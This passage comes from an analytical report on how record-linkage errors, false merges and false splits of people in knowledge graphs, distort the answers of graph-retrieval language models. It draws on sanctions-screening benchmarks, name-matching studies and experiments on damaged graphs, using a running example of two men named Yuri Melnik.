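In an attribute lookup, the error is limited to one field. For instance, the merged node has the engineer's date of birth, which is wrong for the broker.

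Linking errors can cancel out in a count. The five original records belong to two men, and the graph has two nodes for them. The model correctly answers "two" when asked how many men named Melnik the records describe, although neither node corresponds to either man. Counts can also be wrong when every link is right, so a wrong count is poor evidence of a wrong link. In *Beyond Similarity Search* (2026), a system that turned questions into database queries was correct in all 15 attempts at counting questions, while graph retrieval was correct in only 6. When graph retrieval failed, it had found the right entity but returned the wrong total.

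False merges appear in path search results disproportionately often. A path search normally returns the shortest route between two people, so it returns a false shortcut instead of a longer true route.

Merging different people into one node also distorts rankings. Betweenness centrality, a common way to find go-betweens, measures how often a person lies on the shortest paths between other people. If a node combines two people from different circles, it lies on every false path that the merge creates between those circles. Velden and colleagues checked 571 names from a network of chemists that identified people by surname and initials. Across the whole network, about 80 percent of nodes represented one person. For two types of node with many links to outside groups, the shares were only 22.5 and 32.1 percent, so most of the apparent go-betweens of these types were several people combined.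 After the researchers separated people who shared a name, the largest connected group shrank from 93.7 to 76.4 percent of the network.

In *Impact of Entity Disambiguation Errors on Social Network Properties*, Diesner, Evans and Kim found that merging records of brain researchers by surname and initials replaced the entire top five on every centrality measure they tried. Names such as "J. Wang" moved into the top five, largely because common Chinese and Korean surnames produce many false merges. Splitting one person into several changed the rankings less. In emails from the energy company Enron, the chairman, Kenneth Lay, had 26 addresses and would have appeared as 26 people, yet one of his addresses still ranked in the top five on three of the four measures. Most agencies have more to match on than initials, so they should expect smaller distortions, but people with common names will still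 be the most exposed to them.

A summary uses everything attached to a node, including every error. *From Local to Global* (Edge, Trinh and colleagues, 2024) introduced Microsoft's GraphRAG software, which divides the graph into communities of closely related nodes and has a language model write a report on each. The model's input space is limited, so GraphRAG adds the best-connected nodes first. The false Melnik, with 21 contacts, is therefore added before people with a dozen real ones. Edge and colleagues consider the system generally resilient to duplicate nodes, because duplicates usually land in the same community. That doesn't help with merges. It helps with splits, but not with the warehouse node, which shares no neighbours with the broker's other records.

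### Five hits from one mistake

The engineer flies often, and border software has matched him to the broker's watchlist entry five times. An analyst might reason that one match could be chance, but that five probably are not.

Suppose a hit is three times as likely when the traveller is the listed man as when he is not. A hit then multiplies the odds that he is the listed man by three, the likelihood ratio. If the odds start at 1 to 99, a probability of 1 percent, one hit raises them to 3 to 99, or about 3 percent. Five independent hits would multiply the starting odds by 3⁵ = 243, giving 243 to 99, or about 71 percent.

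But the hits are not independent, because the software compared the same name with the same entry by the same rule each time. After the first hit, the other four were certain to follow whether or not the engineer was the broker, so each has a likelihood ratio of 1, and five hits justify the same 3 percent as one. The first hit should raise the odds threefold at most. If the analyst already knew that the names were alike, it added nothing, and if an officer checked the engineer's fingerprints and cleared him, the odds should have fallen.

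Sources corroborate each other only if they could have disagreed. A fingerprint match and an informant's identification of the suspect's photograph could each have pointed to someone else, so multiplying the weight of their evidence would be justified. It would not be justified for five databases that copied the same watchlist entry, because they would agree even if the entry were wrong.

Graph software can automatically give a link more weight when reports repeat it. GraphRAG weights a link between two nodes by the number of times the relationship appears in the source text. *VDGR-RAG* (2026), a system for company documents, merges nodes with the same name and adds up the weights of their duplicate links. If five reports repeat one officer's guess that Melnik knows Tarasenko, the link gets a weight of 5. Neither this weight nor a line stating that the connection appears in five reports would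 show a model that they all came from one officer. Audits would need to check whether agencies keep enough information about past hits to correct for this.

### Why the model may be unable to tell

Language models are good at spotting inconsistencies, but the argument below gives conditions under which no model, however capable, can notice that Yuri Melnik is two people.

1. The model's answer depends only on the question and the text it receives. Wu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *MemGraphRAG*, write this as a formula, in which the answer is LLM(Retriever(*q*, *G*)) for a question *q* and a graph *G*.
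2. Two different histories could have produced the same text. In one, a single Yuri Melnik works for a pump maker and deals with Tarasenko. In the other, two men do these things, and a false merge combined them.
3. Since the text is the same, the model answers "one man" with the same probability in both histories. Call this probability *p*.
4. The model is right with probability *p* in the first history and 1 − *p* in the second. Whatever it gains in one, it loses in the other.
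5. If a share *b* of the nodes with this text are false merges, the model's expected accuracy is (1 − *b*)*p* + *b*(1 − *p*). No value of *p* makes this higher than the larger of *b* and 1 − *b*, which the model can reach by always giving the commoner answer.

Here *b* is the base rate of false merges. When *b* is 5 percent, a model that always answers "one man" is right 95 percent of the time but never finds a false merge. A model that flags a fifth of these nodes and does no better than chance finds a fifth of the false merges, but 95 percent of its flags are false alarms and its accuracy is only 77 percent.

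Smith and colleagues describe two men to whom this could easily happen, both named Khalid Mehmood and both on Pakistan's list of proscribed persons. The matching software that OpenSanctions used gave the pair a score of 0.98, close to the maximum, although they have different national ID numbers and different fathers. If a merge kept only one ID number and one father's name, the resulting record could just as well describe one man. This is more likely when records have few filled fields, and the median record in the dataset has only five.

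The argument also applies to splits. If one person is split into two nodes and retrieval returns only one of them, the retrieved text is the same whether or not the other node exists.

### What breaks the argument

Every step depends on the text being identical in both histories and on the model knowing nothing else. Either condition can fail.

**Contradictory fields.** A node with two fathers or two birth years is more likely to be a false merge. In the earlier illustration, records of different people disagreed on birth year 98 percent of the time and records of the same person 5 percent, so a disagreement multiplies the odds of a false merge by about 20. At a base rate of 5 percent, this raises the probability to about 51 percent, which is enough to justify a review but not to prove a false merge. Records of one person can also disagree, as the broker's do in giving his birth year as both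 1984 and 1948. The false merge in the example contains no such contradiction, because the broker's "1984" agrees with the engineer's 12 March 1984.

A wrong link can produce an impossible timeline. If the engineer crossed the border at Frankfurt airport at 14:05 and police stopped the broker's car in Hamburg at 14:20 the same day, the same man could not have done both. This is stronger evidence that they are two people than a mismatched date of birth, but somebody else may have used his passport, or one of the clocks may have been wrong. Detecting the conflict also requires the graph to store exact times and retrieval to return both events. It can't be detected if the graph stores only "travelled with Anna Brandt" and "associate of Oleg Tarasenko".

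The shape of the network gives a weaker clue to a false merge. When a person's contacts fall into two groups with no ties between them, the record may combine two people, as it did for most such go-betweens among Velden's chemists. But an arms broker with a day job at a pump maker would have the same two groups, and intelligence analysts are often looking for people with such double lives.

A model can also use information from its training. If newspapers have written about two politicians with the same name, the model may have learned that they are different people and may flag a graph that treats them as one. Its training data is unlikely to include anything about a private engineer in Hamburg. The data may show that Melnyk is a very common surname in Ukraine, which should raise the model's estimate of *b*. That would help the model choose which nodes to send for review, but it still could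 not separate true nodes from false ones when their text is the same.

A model that can read all four source records can detect how little connects the police report to the passport records. It can then report that the link to Tarasenko is weak, even though it can't determine whether the link is false. If the records are equally consistent with one man and with more than one, only new information, such as fingerprints, can show whether the link is correct.

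### How summaries remove the contradictions

A summary can contain evidence of a false merge only if the descriptions it summarises do. It can easily leave some of that evidence out, and then more false merges become indistinguishable from real people.

GraphRAG collects every description of an entity and uses a language model to condense them. According to documentation of the code on Mintlify, the summary then replaces the original list, to save space and make the descriptions consistent. Suppose the list for Yuri Melnik includes "engineer at a pump maker, lives with his parents" and "runs a smuggling network, lives with his wife". A reader who sees both lines might well wonder whether they describe the same man, but would have no reason to wonder after seeing only a summary such as "a Hamburg engineer with links to arms trafficking".

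Some systems go further and resolve contradictions on purpose. *HVM-GraphRAG* (2026) gives a language model instructions for three kinds of conflict:

- If two facts about the same entity contradict each other, the model keeps the more accurate or better sourced one and discards the other.
- If they could have been true at different times, it adds dates so that both fit.
- If they differ only in detail, such as a city and the country it is in, it can keep both.

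These rules are sensible when the entity is one person. When they are applied to a false merge, they remove the evidence that two people were merged. The second father's name is discarded as an error, the two employers become successive jobs with dates, and the partial birth date becomes a less detailed version of the full one. None of the three rules allows for the possibility that both facts are correct and belong to different people.

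Some systems, such as Zheng and colleagues' method, summarise only long descriptions. A node that combines two people reaches the length limit sooner than either would alone, so the nodes where the original descriptions are most needed may be the first to lose them.

Other designs keep more of the evidence. Wu and colleagues trace each fact to its source passage, and their system rereads the passages when facts conflict. A model can then detect that the facts describe two people, if its instructions allow that answer. Cognee, which makes memory software for AI systems, has deprecated a function that rewrote entity descriptions. It now recommends one that checks each entity's facts against the source documents and their dates, and leaves the descriptions as extracted. *Ontology-Guided Knowledge Graph Construction and Robust Evidence Retrieval for Indian Knowledge Systems* (2026) describes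 an optional step that connects likely duplicates across books with "same as" links. But the main procedure still merges nodes, and the paper cautions that its provenance is not a permanent record of every extraction, so a model that tries to trace a fact to its source may find that the passage is missing.

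## Benchmark tests of record matching on sanctions and intelligence data

Intelligence agencies rarely publish error rates for their matching software. The closest public substitute is sanctions data, which shares difficulties such as transliterated names, partial dates of birth and people with reasons to hide. In March 2026, Smith and colleagues released OpenSanctions Pairs, a benchmark of 755,540 pairs of records, each labeled as a match or non-match. The records come from 293 sources in 45 jurisdictions and describe about a million people, companies and other entities.

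### How the pairs got their labels

The labels are a by-product of OpenSanctions' ordinary work. Blocking software proposes pairs of records that share part of a name, an identifier, a phone number or some other detail. An analyst compares the two records, looks for outside information if the case is unclear, and enters a decision. Analysts prioritize precision over recall, so some true matches probably have the wrong label. Smith and colleagues describe the labels as expert judgments on incomplete evidence.

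The software automatically labelled 254,242 of the pairs, about a third of the total. These are relational pairs, such as two records of a minister's term in office, which the software merges once an analyst has merged the two records of the minister. They make up about 44 percent of all matches in the benchmark. If the analyst merged two different ministers by mistake, the label on their terms is wrong too, and the benchmark penalises any system that correctly keeps the terms apart. Smith and colleagues accept that the automatic pairs inflate the scores, but argue that they inflate every system's score equally and leave the rankings intact. That would be true only if every system found these pairs equally easy.

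The pairs that analysts labelled as non-matches include the two Khalid Mehmoods, who have different fathers and identity numbers. OpenSanctions' matching software nevertheless scored them at 0.98. The software computes its score from 18 features that compare names, dates, identifiers, countries and genders, and the identical name and country evidently outweighed the conflicting identity numbers. Even a stricter threshold of 0.95 would have merged the two men.

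### Some systems merge too much and others split

Smith and colleagues compared this software with language models. They gave each model two records and told it to look for contradictions and answer "same" unless it found one. The main score was F1, the harmonic mean of precision and recall. The last two columns of the table show how many errors of each kind a system made per 1,000 pairs.

| System | Precision | Recall | F1 | False merges | False splits |
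|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenSanctions' rule-based matcher | 84.5% | 99.4% | 91.3% | 141 | 4 |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 86.8% | 99.4% | 92.7% | 116 | 4 |
| GPT-5.2 Pro | 98.4% | 98.7% | 98.5% | 13 | 10 |
| GPT-4o | 98.8% | 99.1% | 99.0% | 9 | 7 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 99.1% | 92.1% | 95.5% | 6 | 61 |

The rule-based matcher's F1 of 91.3 percent is only slightly above the roughly 87 percent that a program would score by answering "match" every time, since 77 percent of the pairs are matches. The matcher accepted 62 percent of the non-matching pairs. OpenSanctions tolerates this because its analysts review the proposed matches, and it would rather give them extra work than miss a match. An agency that merged records automatically at the same setting would create many records that combine different people, as in the Khalid Mehmood case.

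Claude Opus 4.5 erred in the opposite direction, making ten times as many false splits as false merges. According to Smith and colleagues, the language models made false splits mainly because they failed to recognise some names across Latin, Cyrillic and Arabic scripts, and because they treated small discrepancies, such as a date that was one day off, as proof that two records described different people.

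The prompt also affects whether a model makes more false merges or more false splits. Software rewrote the instructions for Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model, after testing variants on 200 practice pairs. Precision rose from 90 to 98 percent and recall fell from 99 to 94 percent. The model's errors changed from mostly false merges to mostly false splits, but F1 improved by less than two points, so an agency that looked only at F1 would have missed the change.

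The original instruction to merge by default makes sense when three quarters of pairs match, but it's risky with sparse records, which contain few details that could conflict. In the Melnik example, nothing in the police report contradicts the engineer's visa application, so a model that followed this instruction would merge the engineer with the arms broker.

Small differences near the top of the table mean little. GPT-5.2 Pro made 18 mistakes on 800 pairs, which is too small a sample to show that it is worse than GPT-4o. The models may also have seen some of the source lists in training, because most of the lists are public.

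### The same errors at a lower base rate

True matches are rare in watchlist screening. GPT-4o had a false positive rate of 3.9 percent and a recall of 99.1 percent. At those rates, if 100 of 10,000 candidate pairs were true matches, it would find 99 of them and wrongly accept about 386 other pairs, so its precision would be about 20 percent. The rule-based matcher's precision would be below 2 percent.

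The ranking would also change. Claude Opus 4.5 would have a precision of about 26 percent and an F1 of about 41 percent, compared with 34 percent for GPT-4o. Claude merges records less readily, which lowers its F1 by four points on the benchmark but helps when nearly every candidate is the wrong person.

The 20 percent estimate for GPT-4o applies to a queue of candidates as difficult as the benchmark's, not to every possible pair in a database. The benchmark's non-matches are hard cases because blocking has already discarded pairs with nothing in common, and any system would reject almost all of those. Gupta (2026), in *Corporate-Family Resolution Is Not a String-Matching Problem*, measured the difference between hard and random non-matches on a related task, deciding whether two US government suppliers belong to the same corporate family. A matcher that compared three-letter fragments of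 names wrongly linked 4.6 percent of unrelated pairs that shared a distinctive word and 0.0 percent of random pairs. The base rate of true matches in a queue of hard candidates may also be higher than 1 percent. In the Texas criminal justice files, blocking left one true match in every 28 pairs, and at that rate GPT-4o's precision would be about half.

### Newer models on sanctions alerts

The models in that comparison are old by the standards of late 2026. Huyut (2026), in *Can Open LLMs Clear Sanctions-Screening Alerts?*, tested three newer open models on a job that banks give to junior analysts. When a name search flags a customer as a possible match for someone on a sanctions list, the analyst applies a written policy and either clears the alert or passes it to an investigator. Of the synthetic customers in the test, 1,200 were people on the UK and EU lists with altered spellings and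 dates of birth, and 11,000 were not on either list.

Huyut compared three models with a simple rule that cleared a customer only if the dates of birth conflicted. The models wrongly cleared 1.5 to 2.2 percent of the listed people whom the search had flagged, and the rule wrongly cleared 1.8 percent. The models were about as safe as the rule, according to a test fixed in advance. But the rule should have cleared none of these people, because no listed customer was meant to have a conflicting date. Huyut traced the rule's errors to a programming mistake that gave 21 listed customers dates too far from the real ones. Without those customers, the rule wrongly cleared nobody, the models wrongly cleared 1.6 to 2.2 percent, and all three models failed the safety test.

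Each model had its own weakness:

- DeepSeek V4.1 Flash treated minor date discrepancies as conflicts, although the policy told it not to.
- Gemma 4 31B mostly mistook typing errors and changes of word order for different names.
- Qwen 3.8 Flash Next usually judged the name and date to be compatible, and then cleared the customer anyway. A reviewer who read only its reasoning would have found nothing wrong.

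The models sent fewer innocent customers to an investigator than the rule did. Of the 1,653 innocent customers the search flagged, the rule sent 298, DeepSeek 206, Qwen 86 and Gemma 7. If 1 percent of flagged customers were truly on a list, precision at these rates would be about 7 percent for DeepSeek, 16 percent for Qwen and 70 percent for Gemma. Real alerts may be harder than synthetic ones, but the models differed so much that an agency could not infer one model's error rate from another's. Huyut also switched off the models' step-by-step reasoning, and larger models might do better.

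The name search caused most of the misses. It raised no alert for 83 of the 1,200 listed customers, so the models never reviewed them. The models wrongly cleared 17 to 24 of the rest. The search found every exact name but only 69 percent of Arabic names in Turkish spelling, such as Abdurrahman for Abd al-Rahman. Adding a second search, based on a language model's numerical representations of names, raised that share to 74 percent.

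### How alike two names must be

Name searches like this one need a threshold for how similar two spellings must be. A common measure is Jaro-Winkler similarity, which runs from 0 to 1. It rises with the number of letters that two names share in roughly the same positions, falls if those letters are out of order, and adds a bonus if the names begin the same way. "Alison" scores 0.89 against "Alisa" and 0.82 against "Mason".

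Kloo, Dabkowski and Huddleston (2019), in *Improving Record Linkage for Counter-Threat Finance Intelligence with Dynamic Jaro-Winkler Thresholds*, studied the Jaro-Winkler measure for US analysts who trace terrorist financing. Their software linked transactions to one another and to lists of designated people, often through misspelled names. Nine earlier papers that they reviewed used thresholds between 0.75 and 0.95, and seven gave no reason for the choice.

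To find better thresholds, they generated 100 misspellings of each of 5,454 first names and 86,161 surnames from the 1990 US census. They compared every name with its misspellings and with 100 other real names of similar length. For each combination of lengths, they chose the threshold at which the share of misspellings missed equalled the share of other names wrongly accepted.

Short names needed lower similarity thresholds because one typing error changes a larger share of a short name. Names of unequal length also needed lower thresholds, since a five-letter string could never match a nine-letter one at a fixed threshold of 0.9. For every combination of lengths, thresholds that varied with length had an F1 score at least as high as any fixed threshold.

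Kloo and colleagues modelled their misspellings on errors in ordinary English words, and they acknowledge that names, especially foreign ones, may be misspelled in different ways. Their simulation contained as many misspellings as other names. In a real database the other names vastly outnumber the misspellings, so these thresholds would produce too many false matches.

Even an ideal threshold leaves some errors. Yuriy and Jurij, two spellings of the arms broker's first name, have a similarity of only 0.73, below every threshold in the nine papers. A threshold low enough to match them would also match many records of different people. No threshold can separate the two Khalid Mehmoods, because their names have a similarity of 1.

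Language models can in principle recognise names that share few letters, but they too vary in how readily they accept a match. In *Same Entity, Different Script*, Gopal, Patil and colleagues (2026) asked several models whether two names, such as a birth name and a pseudonym, belonged to the same person. They used 601 pairs of names and changed only the script. With questions in Marathi, Qwen2.5-7B recognised 35.1 percent of the true pairs in Latin letters and 8.5 percent in Devanagari, the usual script for Marathi. It rejected more than 98 percent of the false pairs in both scripts. Gemma-2-2b was biased towards accepting pairs. In Devanagari, it accepted 92 percent of the true pairs and about 75 percent of the false ones.

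These are small, older models, and the task partly tests recall of a person's aliases. But Qwen had much of the relevant information, and much of its problem was that it required too much agreement before answering "yes". Gopal and colleagues added a constant to its internal score for "yes", which raised its average accuracy on true and false pairs from 52.5 to 87.9 percent.

### Whose records the software misses

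If unusual spellings cause missed matches, people whose names officials often misspell will be missed more often. Lam, Cortina-Borja and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Cluster-based name embeddings reduce ethnic disparities in record linkage quality*, using 848,566 voter records from North Carolina. They altered some names, following patterns from a decade of real changes in the register, and linked the altered records back to the originals. They aimed for a threshold at which the software missed about 20 percent of true matches overall.

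The differences between ethnic groups were modest when errors were equally common in every group, but became extreme when Lam and colleagues gave minority voters more errors. The table compares a standard matcher, which gives less weight to common names, with an experimental one that compares first names by features such as length and the ratio of vowels to consonants.

| Group | Missed by standard matcher | Missed by experimental matcher |
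|---|---|---|
| Non-Hispanic White | 15% | 18% |
| Non-Hispanic Black | 24% | 19% |
| Asian | 46% | 22% |
| Hispanic | 52% | 28% |
| Indigenous or Pacific Islander | 75% | 34% |

(The study's abstract calls some of these gaps differences in false matches, but the results show that they are differences in missed ones.)

The study assumed that errors occurred in about 1 percent of White voters' names and more than two thirds of Indigenous or Pacific Islander voters' surnames. It therefore shows how software turns unequal data quality into unequal linkage, but not how unequal data quality is in real databases. It also matched records on little besides names, while an agency would often have a full date of birth or a passport number.

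The experimental matcher narrowed the gaps, but its overall false match rate was 4.28 percent, nearly eight times the standard matcher's 0.55 percent. The increase was concentrated in groups with many simulated errors. At a border, narrowing the gaps this way would mean finding more of the listed people in those groups but also stopping more innocent people in them.

### From pairs to whole people

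A system can match pairs of records accurately and still group records from different people. *Entity Resolution in Practice* (Pavani, Aluri and colleagues, 2026), a study from the retailer Walmart, tested both pair matching and clustering on 5 million voter records. The best matcher had an F1 of 99.3 percent on a held-out set of pairs. In a separate test of clustering, a cautious method that attached each record only to its best match scored 66.7 percent. Chaining all the links together, as in the Melnik example, scored 0.2 percent. About 999 of every 1,000 pairs of records that chaining put in the same cluster belonged to different voters.

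Chaining can improve matching in some cases. On a small set of academic citations, it raised F1 from 32 to 89 percent by joining fragments that belonged together. Pavani and colleagues conclude that chaining is safe when precision is above 90 percent, but in one of their own tests, on a set of place names, it lowered F1 from 89 to 77 percent even though precision beforehand was 99.4 percent.

They blame much of the damage on records with few filled fields. A restaurant listing with only a name matches both the Portland and the Seattle branch, and so links the two. The police report with an initial and a birth year connected the two Melniks in the same way. On a set of restaurants, Pavani and colleagues required stronger evidence for sparse records and forbade links between records with conflicting identifiers. Cluster purity, which measures how far each cluster is limited to records of one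 real restaurant, rose from 52 to 84 percent. Forbidding links between records with conflicting identity numbers would have kept the two Khalid Mehmoods apart, but it could also split the records of a man who has two passports.

Other methods use the pattern of links around each record. In *Probabilistic linkage with graphs*, Lauren, White and colleagues (2026) compared eleven clustering methods on synthetic data and on 6.9 million laboratory records from South Africa's HIV programme. Leiden, the best method on the HIV records, finds densely connected groups and can cut a lone link between two of them. Compared with chaining, it removed 37 percent of the avoidable error. The largest reduction on any dataset was 66 percent, on synthetic records of historical figures. Most of the gain came from finding missed matches. On the HIV records, the share of missed matches fell by 58 percent and the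 share of false matches by only 17.5 percent, so the method would help an agency less if its main problem is false merges.

How researchers count errors also affects which method looks best. A cluster of 100 records contains 4,950 pairs, while 50 clusters of two contain only 50, so a score based on all pairs mostly reflects the largest clusters. Lauren and colleagues chose one record in each cluster and compared the others with it, which gives small clusters more weight. This suits an analyst who asks about one person at a time. For path searches, a very large false cluster may deserve the extra weight it gets from counting all pairs, because it creates many false shortcuts.

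Better pair scores don't guarantee better clusters. When Gupta removed blocking and had the software compare every pair of companies in the test data, pairwise F1 rose from 32.2 to 39.4 percent, but the share of corporate families it reconstructed exactly fell from 16.6 to 14.9 percent. The test included only 181 families, so the fall could be due to chance. For similar reasons, *ICE-ID* (2025), a benchmark of historical census records, recommends reporting scores for both pairs and clusters.

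Pair benchmarks also leave out matches that blocking never proposes. A recall of 99 percent on OpenSanctions Pairs means that a system found 99 percent of the matches that OpenSanctions' software had proposed and its analysts had accepted. In Gupta's data, seven blocking methods together proposed only 6.8 percent of the true links between companies whose names had no distinctive word in common. Those links connect parent companies to their subsidiaries, which makes them harder to find than two spellings of one name, but a smuggler with an unrelated alias would present much the same problem.

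An agency that tested only the records of people on its watchlist could also overstate its precision. According to *How to Evaluate Entity Resolution Systems*, such a test misses wrong links to records outside the subset. It would miss the arms broker's link to the engineer, who is not on the list.

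## Experiments with language models on damaged graphs

The most direct way to measure the harm from a false merge would be to merge two people in a graph where researchers already know everyone's identity, ask a language model about both, and compare its answers with the truth. Researchers have mostly run experiments that reproduce part of a linkage error. They have merged duplicate concepts, scrambled or deleted facts about famous people, renamed the answers to quiz questions, and given models documents about several people with the same name.

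### Merging 40 percent of a graph's entities

In October 2025, Zheng and colleagues tested whether merging duplicates would improve a model's answers. They used graphs that a language model had extracted from four collections of documents, on agriculture, computer science, law and a mixture of subjects. Graphs made this way contain many duplicates, such as "LLMs", "Large Language Models" and "modelos de lenguaje grandes". Their system, DEG-RAG, merges the most similar entities until the graph has 40 percent fewer entities. It also deletes relationships that a language model rates very low.

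Four graph retrieval systems then answered 125 questions about each collection, once from the original graph and once from the cleaned one. A language model judged each pair of answers twice, with the order reversed the second time. Across the 16 combinations of system and collection, answers from the cleaned graph won 50 to 58 percent of the overall verdicts. They led in 15 combinations and tied in one.

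With 125 questions, chance can move a win rate by six points or more, so most of these leads are weak evidence on their own. Together they suggest a small real benefit, although the 16 tests are not independent because the same questions recur across the four systems. The cleaned graph also did better on all four collections when GPT-4o-mini or Gemini 2.5 Flash replaced the original model.

On the legal and mixed collections, merging as many as 70 percent of the entities did no visible harm. Zheng and colleagues suggest that the smaller graph was less repetitive and had shorter paths between related ideas. They acknowledge that at this level the software merges things that are only loosely similar.

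Some merges were clearly false. In the computer science graph, DEG-RAG merged "Naive Bayes Model" and "Support Vector Machine Model" into "Decision Tree", although these are three different classification methods. The researchers did not count the wrong merges, because they decided in advance what share of entities to remove and judged only the answers.

They also tried merging entities at random. This did worse than leaving out either half of the cleaning process, so it matters which entities the software merges. But random merging is a poor model of how people's records get merged by mistake, because it joins entities that have nothing in common, whereas matching software wrongly joins people whose records look alike.

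### What the judge rewarded

The judging model scored answers on comprehensiveness, diversity and "empowerment" (how well an answer helped the reader understand the topic and make informed judgments). It received the question and the two answers, but no correct answer to check them against.

These criteria make sense for broad questions about farming or computer science, but they could favour the wrong answer to a question about a person. An answer drawn from the merged Melnik node would cover pump engineering, a trip with Anna Brandt and an arms-trafficking network. A judge without the facts could easily rate it as more comprehensive and more diverse than the correct answer, which has only an employer and a travelling companion. The cleaned graphs had their largest lead on diversity, where they won up to 64 percent of comparisons.

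The result at 70 percent therefore shows that a language model can rate topical answers just as highly after heavy merging, but it is not evidence that merging two people is harmless.

### Why graph retrieval needs some merging

Zheng and colleagues also put forward a proposition: without any entity resolution, graph retrieval reduces to ordinary text retrieval. Their argument has four steps.

1. A language model extracts facts from each passage of text separately, so every fact comes from a single passage.
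2. If the system never joins entities, a person who appears in two passages becomes two nodes. No relationship crosses from one passage to another, and the graph consists of as many disconnected pieces as there are passages.
3. A search can then only pick out the pieces that seem relevant to the question, which is how ordinary retrieval picks out passages.
4. The model receives the same information either way, so it gives the same answers.

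The paper calls this an intuitive argument, not a formal proof, and it depends on several assumptions. Both systems must use the same model and add retrieved material to the question in the same way. Ordinary retrieval must select passages by relevance, and graph retrieval must select facts by matching the question to entities. The last step also treats the facts extracted from a passage as equivalent to the passage. Extraction always omits some of the text, so a graph without merging could do worse than ordinary retrieval.

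The extreme case is also rare, because popular systems already merge entities with identical names. The argument also concerns graphs extracted from text. A company register, by contrast, links directors to firms through its own identity numbers, so it has useful connections before anyone joins it to another database.

If its assumptions hold, the proposition establishes that the advantage of a graph comes entirely from connections between passages. Merging creates these connections, and a false merge creates them as effectively as a true one. The proposition does not establish how many false merges an answer can tolerate.

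### Scrambled facts

In *Can Knowledge Graphs Make Large Language Models More Trustworthy?*, Sui, He and colleagues (2024) deliberately damaged a graph to find out how much error it could contain before it stopped being useful. In their benchmark, OKGQA, models write paragraph-length answers to questions such as why Richard Nixon resigned. The facts come from DBpedia, a database built from Wikipedia. After pruning, the graph for a typical question has 48 entities and 152 relationships.

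Software splits each answer into separate claims and checks them against Wikipedia. Wikipedia supported 55 percent of GPT-4o's claims when the model had no graph and 73 to 76 percent when it had one, depending on whether it received separate facts, chains of facts or a connected piece of the graph.

The researchers then altered a growing share of the relationships by swapping the labels of two relationships, replacing a label with a similar but wrong one, redirecting a relationship to a different entity, or deleting it. When the model received separate facts or chains, the graph helped only until about half of the relationships were damaged. Beyond that point, a model that reasoned step by step without any graph did better. Wrong labels did the most harm, and with them the graph helped only up to about 40 percent damage. Damage affected the model less throughout when it received connected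 pieces of the graph.

Sui and colleagues find this reassuring, since a well-maintained public database is unlikely to be half wrong. For a false merge, however, the relevant error rate is that of the merged node rather than the whole graph, because a question about Melnik draws on that one node. Of the 21 contacts on the merged Melnik node, 9 (43 percent) are false if the question is about the engineer, and 12 (57 percent) are false if it is about the broker, even though the rest of the graph may be almost perfect.

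Of the four kinds of damage, redirecting a relationship is the closest to a false merge, because it attaches a fact to the wrong entity. But random redirection produces scattered errors, many of them absurd, whereas a false merge moves every fact about one person to another person with a similar name, and those facts are consistent with one another.

### Missing facts

Deleting facts comes closer to a false split, which makes some of the graph's information about a person unreachable. In *Evaluating Knowledge Graph Based Retrieval Augmented Generation Methods under Knowledge Incompleteness*, Zhou, Zhu and colleagues (2025) deleted 5, 10 or 20 percent of all facts at random. In a separate test, they deleted a single fact from one of the shortest routes between the subject of a question and its answer.

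The graph was Freebase, a large public database, and the questions came from two standard sets. The table gives results for one of them, WebQSP. Accuracy here is the share of correct answers that appear in the model's output.

| System | Intact graph | 20% of facts deleted at random | One fact deleted on a route to the answer | No graph |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RoG | 76.8% | 72.2% | 65.4% | 50.5% |
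| ToG | 44.2% | 41.6% | 38.3% | 34.6% |
| G-Retriever | 53.4% | 50.9% | 49.4% | 29.7% |

Removing one well-placed fact lowered all three systems' scores more than removing a fifth of the graph. The difference was much smaller on the other set of questions, which need more steps, and RoG scored about 53 percent in both cases.

The systems often failed even though another route to the answer existed. One question asked which country Justin Bieber was born in. After the researchers deleted his nationality, the graph still recorded that he was born in London, Ontario, and that London is in Canada. None of the three systems answered "Canada"; RoG gave the city and G-Retriever gave the province.

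In the networks of scientists that Fegley and Torvik studied, the two halves of a falsely split person usually stayed connected through a shared colleague. This finding is less reassuring for language models, because the connection helps only if the system follows it, and these systems tended to depend on their usual route.

A deletion still differs from a split in two respects. Splitting the arms broker moves a whole group of facts at once, including his firm and all four contacts on the warehouse node. The facts also still exist under another spelling, so a text search might recover them, which is impossible after a deletion. Zhou and colleagues acknowledge that some of the facts they deleted could not have been inferred from what remained, so part of the loss does not reflect how well the systems reason.

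### When a model follows the graph

What a model learned in training may contradict the graph. Dell'Oro tested such conflicts on 1,462 of the WebQSP questions in a 2026 thesis at the Politecnico di Milano, *Measuring Contextual Adherence in LLM-based Reasoning over Knowledge Graphs*. Dell'Oro changed the correct answer to each question and made the same change throughout that question's graph.

Each graph had four versions. Three changed the answers slightly, significantly or comically. Years were changed by 3, 30 or 100 years respectively, while a language model wrote the three variants for names and places. The fourth version replaced most answers with eight meaningless characters. A model's response counted as adherent if it gave the altered fact, resistant if it gave the original, and incorrect if it gave neither.

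The table shows the results for GPT-4.1 nano, a small model. RoG has a model propose types of relationship to follow and then looks them up. GCR restricts the model to producing only paths that exist in the graph.

| Change to the answer | GCR: adherent | GCR: resistant | GCR: incorrect | RoG: adherent | RoG: resistant | RoG: incorrect |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 87% | – | 13% | 80% | – | 20% |
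| Slight | 64% | 10% | 26% | 50% | 21% | 30% |
| Significant | 52% | 11% | 37% | 39% | 20% | 41% |
| Comical | 63% | 10% | 27% | 42% | 25% | 33% |
| Meaningless characters | 24% | 21% | 55% | 7% | 35% | 58% |

When the change was readable, the model gave the false answer in roughly 40 to 65 percent of cases and restored the true answer in 10 to 25 percent. The full-sized GPT-4.1 gave similar results with readable changes, though Dell’Oro tested it on only 86 questions. A third system, ToG, usually failed to find any path with the small model.

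When an answer departed from the altered graph, the model had usually received a path to the altered fact but had not used it. Missing paths explained no more than 30 percent of the departures in any altered version, so most of the variation comes from how the model weighs what it has received.

Whether a model follows a false fact depends partly on how plausible the fact is. In Dell'Oro's thesis, models followed meaningless characters least, although GCR followed comical changes about as often as slight ones. Dell'Oro also cites ClashEval, an earlier test with ordinary documents, in which models followed false information less as it moved further from the truth. A false merge would be highly plausible, because every fact on the merged node is a real fact about a real person.

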